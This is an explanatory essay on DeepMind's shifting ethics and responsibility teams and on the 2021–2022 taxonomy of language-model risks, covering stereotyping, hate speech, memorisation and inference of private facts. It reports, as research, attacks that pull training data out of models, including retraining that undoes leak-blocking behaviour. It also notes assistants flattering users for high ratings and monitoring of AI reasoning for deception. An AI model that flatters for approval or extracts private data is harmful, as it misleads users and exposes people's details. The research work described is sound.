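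In the meantime, DeepMind set up a review body with more practical influence. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) describes an internal committee that met every two weeks to examine projects and papers. Before releasing AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts on matters such as whether the predictions could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee was involved before release, when advice can still change a product. But all its members worked for DeepMind, so it had none of the independence that critics had asked for in 2017.

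DeepMind's leaders also sought more independence for the whole company. According to Time magazine, their bid failed in 2021, and the private ethics board they had hoped would govern the use of DeepMind's technology met only once. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the combined company, which was now responsible for Gemini, the family of models Google uses in its products.

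In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety department, which it was expanding to do more testing. The transfer from Google Research brought Google DeepMind staff who had never belonged to the 2017 unit, which makes any later connection to that unit harder to trace.

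Google's early promises to DeepMind came to offer little protection against military use of its technology. Time reported that when Google bought DeepMind, the founders obtained a promise that it would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2024 DeepMind employees circulated a letter objecting to Google's contracts with armed forces. Three months later, four people with knowledge of the matter told the magazine that Google had done none of the things the letter asked for.

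In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, by then a senior Google executive, announced the change. Manyika had been one of the unit's outside fellows in 2017, when it planned to study autonomous weapons, among other subjects.

### What an in-house ethicist could change

Gabriel worked at DeepMind throughout this period. The Guardian profiled him in June 2026, and TNW reported that he had for a time been the only philosopher at any leading AI laboratory. His job was to foresee the ethical consequences of what the engineers were building.

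Gabriel and his team later produced a 267-page report on AI assistants, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. They described alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Under this definition, an assistant can go wrong by serving one of them at another's expense. For example, an assistant that books the hotel paying Google the highest commission serves the developer at the user's expense. An assistant that follows its user's instructions to make many false bookings at a restaurant, so that the user can choose a table later, harms the restaurant and other diners.

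Flattery is a more awkward case because the user may enjoy it. An assistant trained to win approval may praise bad business plans. Gabriel calls this "social reward hacking", where the user gives high ratings to poor advice.

The Guardian credited Gabriel's work as part of the reason Google trains its models not to pretend to be people. This is the clearest example of an effect on a product, and it matters because a person who believes a chatbot has feelings may trust it too much or tell it too much. But other researchers and some lawmakers had asked for the same rule, and Google probably lost little by adopting it. Showing how much influence an ethicist's objection had would require a case in which Google gave up a profitable feature or delayed a model.

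Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, compared the job to making a knife. The maker can't control what people do with it but can cover the blade and warn them. Google has more control over its models than a knife maker has over a knife once it is sold, because it runs them on its own computers, can see much of what people do with them, and can change or withdraw them after release. Hassabis has described the competition between AI companies as "wartime", and it is hard to ask for a delay in those conditions.

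### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) contains their messages to staff. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet.

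Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). He would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai on AGI. Google also had commercial difficulties. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, as Nolan pointed out, and the company had lost one of Gemini's leaders to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

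Some employees saw the change as the end of a separate DeepMind. One unnamed engineer told Fortune (2026) that "a lot of people are quite upset by it" because Hassabis was stepping back and DeepMind was losing some of its distance from Alphabet. Another said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Google denied that power was shifting from London to its California headquarters. The two engineers can't speak for the whole staff, but DeepMind did lose its stand-alone chief executive.

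Later that month, the Wall Street Journal obtained an internal email about the responsibility team. Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarised the newspaper's report that Google was moving the team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users' minds. The move was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

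Staff told their managers that the change would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to move to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also described a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them influence safety across all its models and products.

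Both sides have a point about conflicts of interest. Google's lobbyists want to persuade governments that its models are safe, so a team that reports to their department may come under pressure to play down a bad test result. But DeepMind also has a conflict, because its managers are responsible for releasing a model that is behind schedule. A team outside DeepMind could in principle find it easier to object.

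The argument about access is harder for Google to answer. In 2024 Google said it was moving responsibility staff into DeepMind so that they would be closer to the models, but two years later it moved a responsibility team out. Someone testing a model for weapons knowledge needs to see early versions, know what went into the training data, and hear about a planned release in time to delay it. The damage may be small if the team keeps those rights in global affairs, but Google did not promise them in its reply, as Drecksler reported it.

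### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026 Google and DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, which resembles the 2017 unit more closely. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum where their own and outside researchers can discuss the largest questions about AGI. It also aims to make academic research understandable to the public. Shane Legg, Manyika and Hassabis argued in the introduction that interdisciplinary thinking was urgent because AGI was approaching.

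Several of the essays return to questions the unit asked in 2017. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for dealing with the economic disruption AI may cause. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of many AI agents that can do more together than any one model, and that people will have to learn to govern it. In 2017 the unit had asked what would happen when AI systems began to interact with each other.

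The DeepMind Institute also publishes work that the unit had left to DeepMind's safety teams. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it for deception. Hassabis contributed a proposal for testing the most advanced models. The institute's main subject is now AGI, which was previously the responsibility of a secret board.

An essay series has even less influence over the company than the unit had. The unit at least set out to help DeepMind's engineers put ethics into practice, while the Institute describes its essays as "conversation starters" and warns readers not to take them as Google's official view. This gives the authors more freedom to disagree with Google, but it also lets the company ignore what they write.

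The Institute does similar work to the unit, and Hassabis and Manyika connect the two. Hassabis led DeepMind when it opened the unit, and Manyika advised the unit from outside before joining Google. However, the Institute has not been shown to be the unit's successor. Its home page traces its origin to "researchers from Google and Google DeepMind" and does not mention the unit, and there is no public evidence that the unit's budget, staff or principles passed to the Institute.

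The responsibility team of 2026 has a slightly better claim to be the unit's successor, because it came out of DeepMind and studies the effects of AI on people. Some of its members may once have worked in the unit or alongside it. But Google had merged and rearranged its responsibility staff several times by then, and testing models for weapons knowledge was not among the unit's original tasks. The strongest link to the unit is the people who stayed and kept publishing, especially Isaac, Gabriel and Legassick, who all co-authored the 2021 language model report.

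## How the 2021 and 2022 taxonomies were made

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) had 23 authors, including Isaac, Gabriel and Legassick. All were listed as affiliated with DeepMind, and three also named a university. The group included the philosophers Julia Haas and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the computational linguist Laura Rimell, and Borja Balle, who works on privacy in machine learning. It also included Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton from AI safety, whose researchers seldom wrote with those in AI ethics.

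They began the work in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. DeepMind published the report on 8 December 2021 with two other papers, and Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) introduced all three in *Language modelling at scale*. One of the other two papers presented Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The other presented RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a huge collection of text as it writes. Irving had also worked on Gopher, and the Gopher paper's lead author, Jack Rae, commented on drafts of the risk report. The authors therefore knew the technology well, but some also had a stake in its success.

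The same 23 people wrote the 2022 paper, a 16-page version for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They had illustrated most risks in the 2021 report with an invented question and a bad answer from a model. In 2022 they dropped these examples and set out the evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk under separate headings.

### *Stochastic Parrots* and the dispute at Google

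In March 2021, while the DeepMind authors were still writing, Bender, Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known earlier paper on the subject. They asked whether language models could be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, and its Switch-C, released about two years later, had about 1.6 trillion. "Stochastic" means random, and the paper's title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats likely combinations of words without knowing what they mean.

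Bender and colleagues began with environmental harm. They cited an estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 57 average people emit in a year. This was an extreme case, because the developers had used a program to search through many possible designs. Google researchers later calculated that the search had emitted about three tonnes. A single training run of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues also asked who would suffer the harm. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

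Bender and colleagues next objected to the training data. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet than others do, so even a huge collection of web pages overrepresents them. The larger the collection, the harder it is to find out what it contains. They called this "documentation debt" and recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document.

They also argued that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, and that readers supply the meaning. Researchers still disagree about whether a model can understand anything, but a fluent false answer can mislead a reader either way.

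The paper was famous before the conference published it. Two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team together. In late 2020 Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, complaining that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked for a fuller explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of its systems.

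Mitchell appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2021) also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September, but their names do not appear on the paper.

*The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a hostile reply, urged scientists not to take the route that Gebru and Bender advocated. But it conceded that nobody could explain in human terms how a large model arrived at its output, and that users who didn't know a model's limits could easily mistake coherence for truth.

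The DeepMind authors cited *Stochastic Parrots* throughout, especially on how models can preserve old social norms. They also drew on an interdisciplinary workshop about large language models and a Stanford report about "foundation models", a name for large models that developers adapt to many uses. They contributed partly by covering a broad range of risks, including scams, malicious code, surveillance, and effects on jobs and artists' livelihoods, which have less to do with a model's size. They also sorted the risks, described a mechanism for each group and recorded whether anyone had yet seen each risk in practice. According to Weidinger and colleagues, nobody had previously proposed a comprehensive taxonomy.

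However, they did not address Bender and colleagues' main question of whether to build larger models at all. DeepMind published their report on the same day it announced a model with 280 billion parameters, 105 billion more than GPT-3.

### From workshops to six risk areas

The authors described their work as part of *responsible innovation*, an approach that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in 2013. Innovators who follow it are meant to anticipate the effects of their work, question their own assumptions, include other people in decisions, and change course in response to what they learn. A company designing a chatbot for hospitals, for example, would consider what might happen if the program misread a symptom, and whether patients wanted it at all. It would involve patients and nurses in its decisions, and be willing to redesign or abandon the product if they raised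 a serious problem.

A taxonomy mainly helps people anticipate problems. In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they began with "horizon-scanning" workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers from different fields. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of future problems. For instance, a health ministry might bring together doctors, vets and statisticians to list the animal diseases that could spread to people next. The ministry could then watch for those diseases even if the group couldn't say how likely each outbreak was.

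The authors then reviewed the literature to better understand the risks and find any they had missed. They read research on the testing and safety of language models, work in gender studies, philosophy and political science, and studies of technology in society. They also used policy papers, news articles and reports by civil society groups. The review added evidence that a workshop in London could easily have missed, such as research on how people in India switch between languages depending on their mood, but keep to one language when using a program that works best in that language.

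In the last step they looked for common themes and sorted the risks into six areas. They used different principles to define these areas. Misinformation is a kind of output, malicious use depends on the user's intention, and human-computer interaction depends on the product being a conversational agent. Some cases therefore belong in two areas. If a chatbot poses as a doctor and recommends the wrong dose, the recommendation is misinformation, and the patient's misplaced trust is a harm of human-computer interaction. This overlap matters little in a checklist, where a developer would just come across the same problem twice, but it would cause more trouble for someone counting incidents by category.

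The account of the method is also short. The authors did not report how many workshops they held, who attended, which search terms they used, or why they rejected any proposed risks, so another team could not repeat the exercise to see whether it produced the same list.

The two versions give the steps in a different order. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they had collected risks from published sources and then added others from their own experience. In 2022 the workshops came first and the reading filled the gaps. They probably alternated between reading and discussion in practice, but the order could affect the result. People who read first may think only of risks close to those they have read about, while a group that starts with discussion may overlook risks that none of its members has experienced.

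### Observed and anticipated risks

The researchers labelled each risk *observed* if they had evidence of it from existing language models, and *anticipated* if it had not yet appeared in them but seemed likely enough to deserve attention. The 2022 paper discusses observed risks in detail and anticipated ones more briefly. The researchers expected to observe more of the anticipated risks over time.

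The label is a judgement about evidence, so it does not show how bad a harm would be. For example, the authors called it an observed risk when a model defines a family as a married man and woman with children, and an anticipated risk when a model writes a working computer virus. They did not rank the 21 risks by severity or likelihood, so a company with limited time and money has to set its own priorities.

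Weidinger and colleagues also applied the labels "observed" and "anticipated" loosely. They listed the stereotypes created by giving an assistant a female identity as an observed risk, but the main evidence was a study of five South Korean voice assistants, and they noted that most such products did not yet use language models. Disinformation went from anticipated in 2021 to observed in 2022, yet two of the main pieces of evidence, a student's fake blog written with GPT-3 and an experiment with machine-written news, were already in the 2021 report. They seem to have reclassified it more because they reinterpreted existing evidence than because they found new evidence.

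### What the authors left out

The taxonomy covers the operation of language models, so it leaves out harms from building and training them. These include the working conditions of people who label data, the mining and manufacturing behind the computers, and the energy used in training. The omission of labelling work is surprising because Isaac had recently made low-paid data labelling one of the main examples in *Decolonial AI*. Leaving out training energy excluded much of the harm that Bender and colleagues had put first. The authors kept an entry for the environmental cost of running models, but in 2022 they acknowledged that most of the available evidence was about training.

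They also left out risks that depend on a particular application, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy, and made an exception only for conversational agents in general. This kept the list short enough to use, and the developers of a general model often don't know what other companies will build with it. But a harm is hard to judge without knowing who will use the product, and the authors admitted that developers struggle to identify the affected communities before a product or its users exist.

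Models that combine language with images or robotics were also outside the scope, because they would need their own assessment. DeepMind presented a model of this kind, Flamingo, which answers questions about pictures, in April 2022, two months before the FAccT conference.

The authors listed 21 harms but did not weigh the risks against the benefits, so the list doesn't show whether language models do more harm than good. They saw "tremendous potential" in the technology and said that weighing its risks against its benefits would need a separate study.

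Weidinger and colleagues excluded dangers that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, which they described as "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". They referred readers to the AI safety literature for those dangers. The horizon scan therefore covered only problems that existing models, or fairly similar ones, could cause.

### The two lists compared

Two of the six areas have new names in the 2022 taxonomy. "Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity" became "Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion", and "Automation, access and environmental harms" became "Environmental and socioeconomic harms". The table lists the 21 risks from 2021, with shortened names, and what happened to each in 2022.

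| Area | Risk in 2021 | 2021 label | Entry in 2022 | 2022 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 1. Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Same | Observed |
| Discrimination | 2. Norms that exclude people | Observed | Same | Observed |
| Discrimination | 3. Toxic language | Observed | Hate speech and offensive language | Observed |
| Discrimination | 4. Worse performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Same | Observed |
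| Information hazards | 5. Leaking private information | Observed | Leaking sensitive information | Observed |
| Information hazards | 6. Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Correctly inferring sensitive information | Anticipated |
| Information hazards | 7. Leaking or inferring other sensitive information | Anticipated | Divided between the two entries above | None |
| Misinformation | 8. False or misleading information | Observed | Same | Observed |
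| Misinformation | 9. Material harm, for example from bad medical or legal advice | Observed | Same | Observed |
| Misinformation | 10. Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Observed | Merged into the entry above | None |
| Malicious uses | 11. Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Same | Observed |
| Malicious uses | 12. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
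| Malicious uses | 13. Code for cyber attacks or weapons | Anticipated | Code for cyber security threats | Anticipated |
| Malicious uses | 14. Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | 15. Overreliance on systems that seem human | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | 16. Exploiting trust, nudging or manipulation | Anticipated | Two entries: obtaining private information; nudging, deception or manipulation | Both anticipated |
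| Human-computer interaction | 17. Stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | Same | Observed |
| Society and environment | 18. Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Same | Observed |
| Society and environment | 19. Inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
| Society and environment | 20. Undermining creative work | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
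| Society and environment | 21. Unequal access to the benefits | Observed | Same | Anticipated |

The 2021 list has 21 risks, 11 observed and 10 anticipated. The 2022 list has 20, ten of each, although Weidinger and colleagues still gave the total as 21. It has one fewer entry under information hazards and one fewer under misinformation, but one more because they split the entry on trust and manipulation. Most likely they kept the old total after rearranging the list, though they may have counted one of the combined headings twice. The miscount doesn't affect the content, but anyone building a test for each of the "21 risks" will need to check which version they are using.

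Some of the edits changed the content. The 2021 report mentioned that coding tools might help create autonomous weapons, but the 2022 entry covers only cyber security. The risk that a model might encourage someone to act unethically had its own entry in 2021, with an invented example in which a model told an unhappy husband that "physical escalation" helps most couples. In 2022 it was reduced to a short passage under material harm. Manipulation got its own entry in 2022, separate from the loss of privacy. The distinction is useful because a chatbot can steer a person's decisions without learning any secrets.

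### One company's workshops

The method's obvious weakness is that the workshops drew on researchers from one company. Weidinger and colleagues called for dialogue with affected communities and the wider public, but they did not report consulting either. As they pointed out, this matters because stereotypes vary from place to place and change over time, so no research team can know all of them, and people who have experienced a stereotype are often best at recognising it. Discrimination by caste, for example, is widespread in India, but a group in London could easily overlook it.

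The literature review made up for some of this. The researchers mentioned caste because they had read research from India. But a review can only find harms that published research already covers. Speakers of a language with few written texts are less likely to appear in that research, for some of the same reasons that they are missing from the training data.

DeepMind had already consulted the public through its citizens' jury with the RSA. The taxonomy left open which harms mattered most, and a jury on language models could have discussed that question, though it would have struggled to assess a technical risk such as a model memorising its training data.

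It made sense to involve insiders because only a few organisations could train large models, and most outside researchers could not examine one directly. The authors argued that this gave developers more responsibility to look for risks early. But insiders may be too hopeful about their own technology. The authors believed that there were "feasible paths to mitigation" for every risk on the list, which was a confident claim about the ten they had not yet seen in language models.

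The authors' reply to the objection is that they never presented the list as finished. The 2021 report called itself a "snapshot in time" and a starting point, described the work as a collaboration "within our own research organisation", and said it would need more expertise and perspectives. The report was frank about these limits, and publishing the list let outsiders criticise it and add to it. But outsiders have less influence when they add to a list a company has already organised than when they help decide what goes on it. The 2022 paper again named engaging "further perspectives" as a next step.

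## Harms from what a language model says: discrimination, leaks and falsehoods

The first three risk areas cover harm that a model's text can cause without anyone intending it. Weidinger and colleagues gave each area a different mechanism: the model reproduces a prejudice from its training data, reveals true information that should have stayed private, or assigns a high probability to a false sentence.

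### Copying a prejudice

A language model can copy the slurs and stereotypes in its training text and still score very well, because its developers measure how closely it matches that text. Weidinger and colleagues said the text is skewed because it records past injustice, such as decades in which employers hired mostly men, and because some communities wrote much less of it than others. A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data, as in the earlier surgeon example. Researchers call this *bias amplification*.

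*Allocational harm* occurs when a system gives one group fewer resources or opportunities, such as loans or job interviews. A program that ranks men above equally qualified women for a job does this kind of harm. *Representational harm* occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or misrepresents a group, even if the group loses no resources or opportunities. An example is a model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman.

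Allocational harm can be hard to remove, as Amazon found when it tried to automate recruitment. Its program learned from the company's earlier hiring decisions and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected how the program treated such words, but it still favoured men. Amazon had too few records of successful female applicants to retrain it, and eventually abandoned the project.

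That program was not a large language model, and neither were most of the other systems that Weidinger and colleagues cited as examples of allocational harm. Nearly all their evidence about language models concerned representational harm. They reasonably expected language models to cause allocational harm too once companies used them to sort CVs or assess borrowers, but in 2021 they had little direct evidence for this.

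### Where the 23% came from

As evidence of stereotyping, the taxonomy cites a finding that GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. The figure comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), by Abid, Farooqi and Zou. They asked GPT-3 to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" 100 times, and did the same for five other religious groups. GPT-3 answered "terrorist" or a closely related word 23 times for Muslims. When the prompt said "Jewish" instead, it answered "money" five times. The 23% is therefore how often GPT-3 gave one answer to one odd prompt, not how often its writing about Muslims mentioned terrorism.

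In another experiment, closer to ordinary writing, they had GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained a word from a list of violent terms. With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", about 15% did. Matching keywords is a crude method because it doesn't distinguish attackers from victims, and "shot" would match an order for two shots of vodka, which appears in one of the researchers' own examples. False matches like that should be about as common for Christians, so they can't easily explain the gap, though stories about attacks on Muslims might explain part of it.

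Abid and colleagues reduced the number of violent continuations by putting a compliment in front of the prompt. The six most effective adjectives, such as "hard-working", cut the share of violent continuations from 66% to 20%, though "calm" made little difference. The compliments seem to have worked by changing the subject, since a prompt that called Muslims "luxurious" led to stories about expensive restaurants.

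OpenAI then released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions and avoid offensive text. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) noted that this version wrote much less toxic text but did hardly any better on general tests of bias. It also examined whether details about an individual would weaken the stereotype. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) found that one such detail, a first name, strengthened it. The original test, repeated on InstructGPT, produced few violent continuations and showed only a weak bias against Muslims. But when they replaced the names of the religions with first names common among their followers, the rate of violent continuations rose several-fold. ChatGPT, a later model, showed a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt.

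The extra training had apparently changed InstructGPT's response to the word "Muslim" more than it had changed the association behind it. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported a similar result for dialect. Models that described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Both studies show that a test which only names the group can miss most of the bias. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the studies can't show how strong the bias is in 2026.

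Some stereotypes are also invisible in any single answer. One story with a male villain is harmless, but if a model writes a thousand stories and none has a female villain, together they promote a stereotype about women. Weidinger and colleagues called this *distributional* stereotyping, and a moderator who reads one story at a time would miss it.

### Hateful language and narrow norms

Models also produce insults and threats, because these are common online. Weidinger and colleagues cited a study by Samuel Gehman and colleagues, who found that models could produce toxic text even from innocuous prompts. DeepMind's researchers found it "straightforward" to get toxic statements out of Gopher. GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, caused offence by inventing a conversation about transgender rights between two real people.

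Deciding which words are hateful is hard because it often depends on who says them. "Queer" was once mainly an insult, but many gay people now use it to describe themselves. Other reclaimed insults, like those that drag queens use among themselves, are still abusive from a stranger, and a model usually doesn't know who is speaking. Refusing to discuss a subject at all can also do harm. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a model that did not answer questions about the Holocaust but did answer questions about the Cultural Revolution, which would leave its users knowing less about the Holocaust.

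A language model can express *exclusionary norms* without using offensive words. A model that writes "woman doctor" but never "man doctor" implies that doctors are male by default, and one that defines a family as a married couple with children leaves out single parents. The evidence for this harm was thin. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues mainly cited GPT-3's failure to name the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop, which shows that models neglect rare things but not that they exclude groups of people.

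Their larger worry was that a model learns from text written before a certain date, while society goes on changing. They borrowed the phrase "frozen moment" from the philosopher Donna Haraway for a technology that preserves a temporary state of affairs. For example, writers used to call any unnamed doctor "he", and many now write "she" or "they". A model trained on the older text would keep writing "he". If millions of people then used it to draft their own writing, "he" would become more common again, and the next model would learn from that text. Weidinger and colleagues called this *value lock-in*, and feared that it could hold back movements that try to change society partly by changing its language.

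They supported the argument with a study by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, which found that models did worse on text written after their training data. Making the models larger did not solve this, but updating them with newer text helped. However, a model can do worse on newer text because the text contains new names and events, so the study is only indirect evidence that models hold on to older values. Companies also now replace their models often, which shortens the time those values stay fixed. The feedback between models and writers is harder to dismiss, because frequent retraining could speed it up.

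### Weaker performance for some languages

The fourth risk in this area doesn't quite fit the mechanism that Weidinger and colleagues proposed for it, in which a model copies the prejudices in its data too faithfully. A model does badly in Javanese because it was trained on too little Javanese. More than 80 million people speak the language, but nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. Seychellois Creole has a different problem, since little digital text exists in it at all.

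Weidinger and colleagues distinguished the language a group uses from the information a model has about the group. A model might write excellent English but have much less information about Kurdish history than about American history, so a Kurdish user who switched to English could still get worse answers about Kurdish history. Performance also varies within a language, by dialect, age and education. Commercial speech recognition systems, for instance, made more mistakes with African American speakers than with white ones. People who get worse service because of their class or schooling may have no legal remedy, because discrimination law in many countries doesn't cover those traits.

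One remedy is for a program to translate a question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. But a word may have a different meaning in the other language, and the answer may assume American customs or laws.

Speakers of smaller languages may also face a greater risk to their privacy. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes research on multilingual models, which found that among similar languages, those with less training data tended to have more of it memorised. A community with little text online could then get poorer answers and have more of its text exposed.

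### When a true statement does harm

Nick Bostrom, one of the unit's six fellows, coined the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone do harm. A company can lose business if a model reveals its trade secrets. A patient who learns of a serious illness from a chatbot has no doctor there to explain what happens next. Making a model more accurate does not prevent these harms, because the information is already true.

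A model can reveal a private fact that it has memorised or inferred. The victim may not notice which has happened, but the remedies differ. A model memorises facts because it acts as a "storage device" for its training data, so developers can remove the fact from the data or change the training. Neither remedy would stop the model from inferring a fact about somebody who was never in the data.

Weidinger and colleagues based their account of memorisation on *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2 and then had to find the few that it had copied from its training data. Suppose one passage contains a ten-digit phone number. A model that was not trained on the number would give each digit a probability of about one in ten, and the whole number about one in ten billion.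 If GPT-2 gives the whole number a probability of one half, it has almost certainly memorised the number.

High probability alone doesn't show that a model has memorized a text, because the model also gives high probability to dull text, such as the same word repeated fifty times. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 with a reference, such as a smaller model or an ordinary file compression program. A compression program can greatly shorten repeated words but not a phone number, so the most suspicious text was text that GPT-2 rated as highly probable but the program could hardly shorten.

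They selected 1,800 passages in this way and, with help from OpenAI, confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Most of it was harmless text such as news headlines, software licences and error messages. But 46 passages named people who weren't in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. All of this was already on the public web. Carlini and colleagues still considered it a breach of privacy, because someone who posts a phone number for questions about a software project hasn't agreed to let a chatbot give it to strangers.

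Larger models memorised more. One web page in GPT-2's training data repeated some links many times. The full-sized model could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none without extra help. GPT-2 also combined memorised fragments into new falsehoods. In one passage, it blamed the real murder of a woman in 2013 on someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. A filter that looked only for copied sentences could have missed this false accusation.

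Weidinger and colleagues wrote that these leaks occurred without any "malicious prompting". GPT-2 did produce the text without such prompting, but finding the private details in it took a determined search. They had a better example of a leak to ordinary users in Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

### How much current models leak

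In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared training data leaks in ordinary use and under attack. They tested three models whose developers had published all the training data, so they could check every output against it. In the attack, they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training document and let it continue. For ordinary use, they gave it everyday sentences that did not appear in the data.

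Under attack, the models scored 4 to 57 times higher on a measure of near-exact copying of whole documents. With everyday sentences as prompts, at most 3 continuations in 10,000 exactly copied at least 50 tokens, compared with 14 to 52 under attack. With no prompt at all, the models usually copied about as much as they did under attack, but most of this was licences, computer code and templates that appear on many websites. Barmina and colleagues did not test the commercial chatbots that most people use.

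Those chatbots seldom emit their training data under the standard tests, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). But the text is still stored in them, and a short period of further training can undo the behaviour that keeps it from coming out. Researchers have used this method to extract pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. That range is too wide to be a good basis for estimating how likely any one person's details are to leak. For ordinary users of chatbots, the risk of a leak seems to have fallen since 2021, but someone with the skill to retrain a model can still extract what it has stored.

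### Working out what nobody told the model

Both versions of the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues list, as an anticipated risk, that a language model could correctly infer private facts about people. They noted that programs could already guess people's politics or age from their tweets with some success, and they expected language models to do better. Like Tomasev and colleagues before them, they warned that even a wrong guess can hurt someone.

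About two years after the 2021 report, Staab, Vero and colleagues observed this risk in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They collected 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit and asked nine models to guess eight facts about each writer, including age, income and place of birth. One user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the same work. The correct answers were judgements by the researchers, who had read the profiles and sometimes searched the web, so the 85% measures how often the model agreed with a careful human reader, which would probably be often enough for a stalker or an advertiser.

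By 2026 models could often identify a person as well as guess facts about them. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. People who link to their own profiles have made little effort to hide, so the researchers expected most anonymous accounts to be harder to identify. They also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had edited for privacy before release, and judged that it had identified nine of the scientists.

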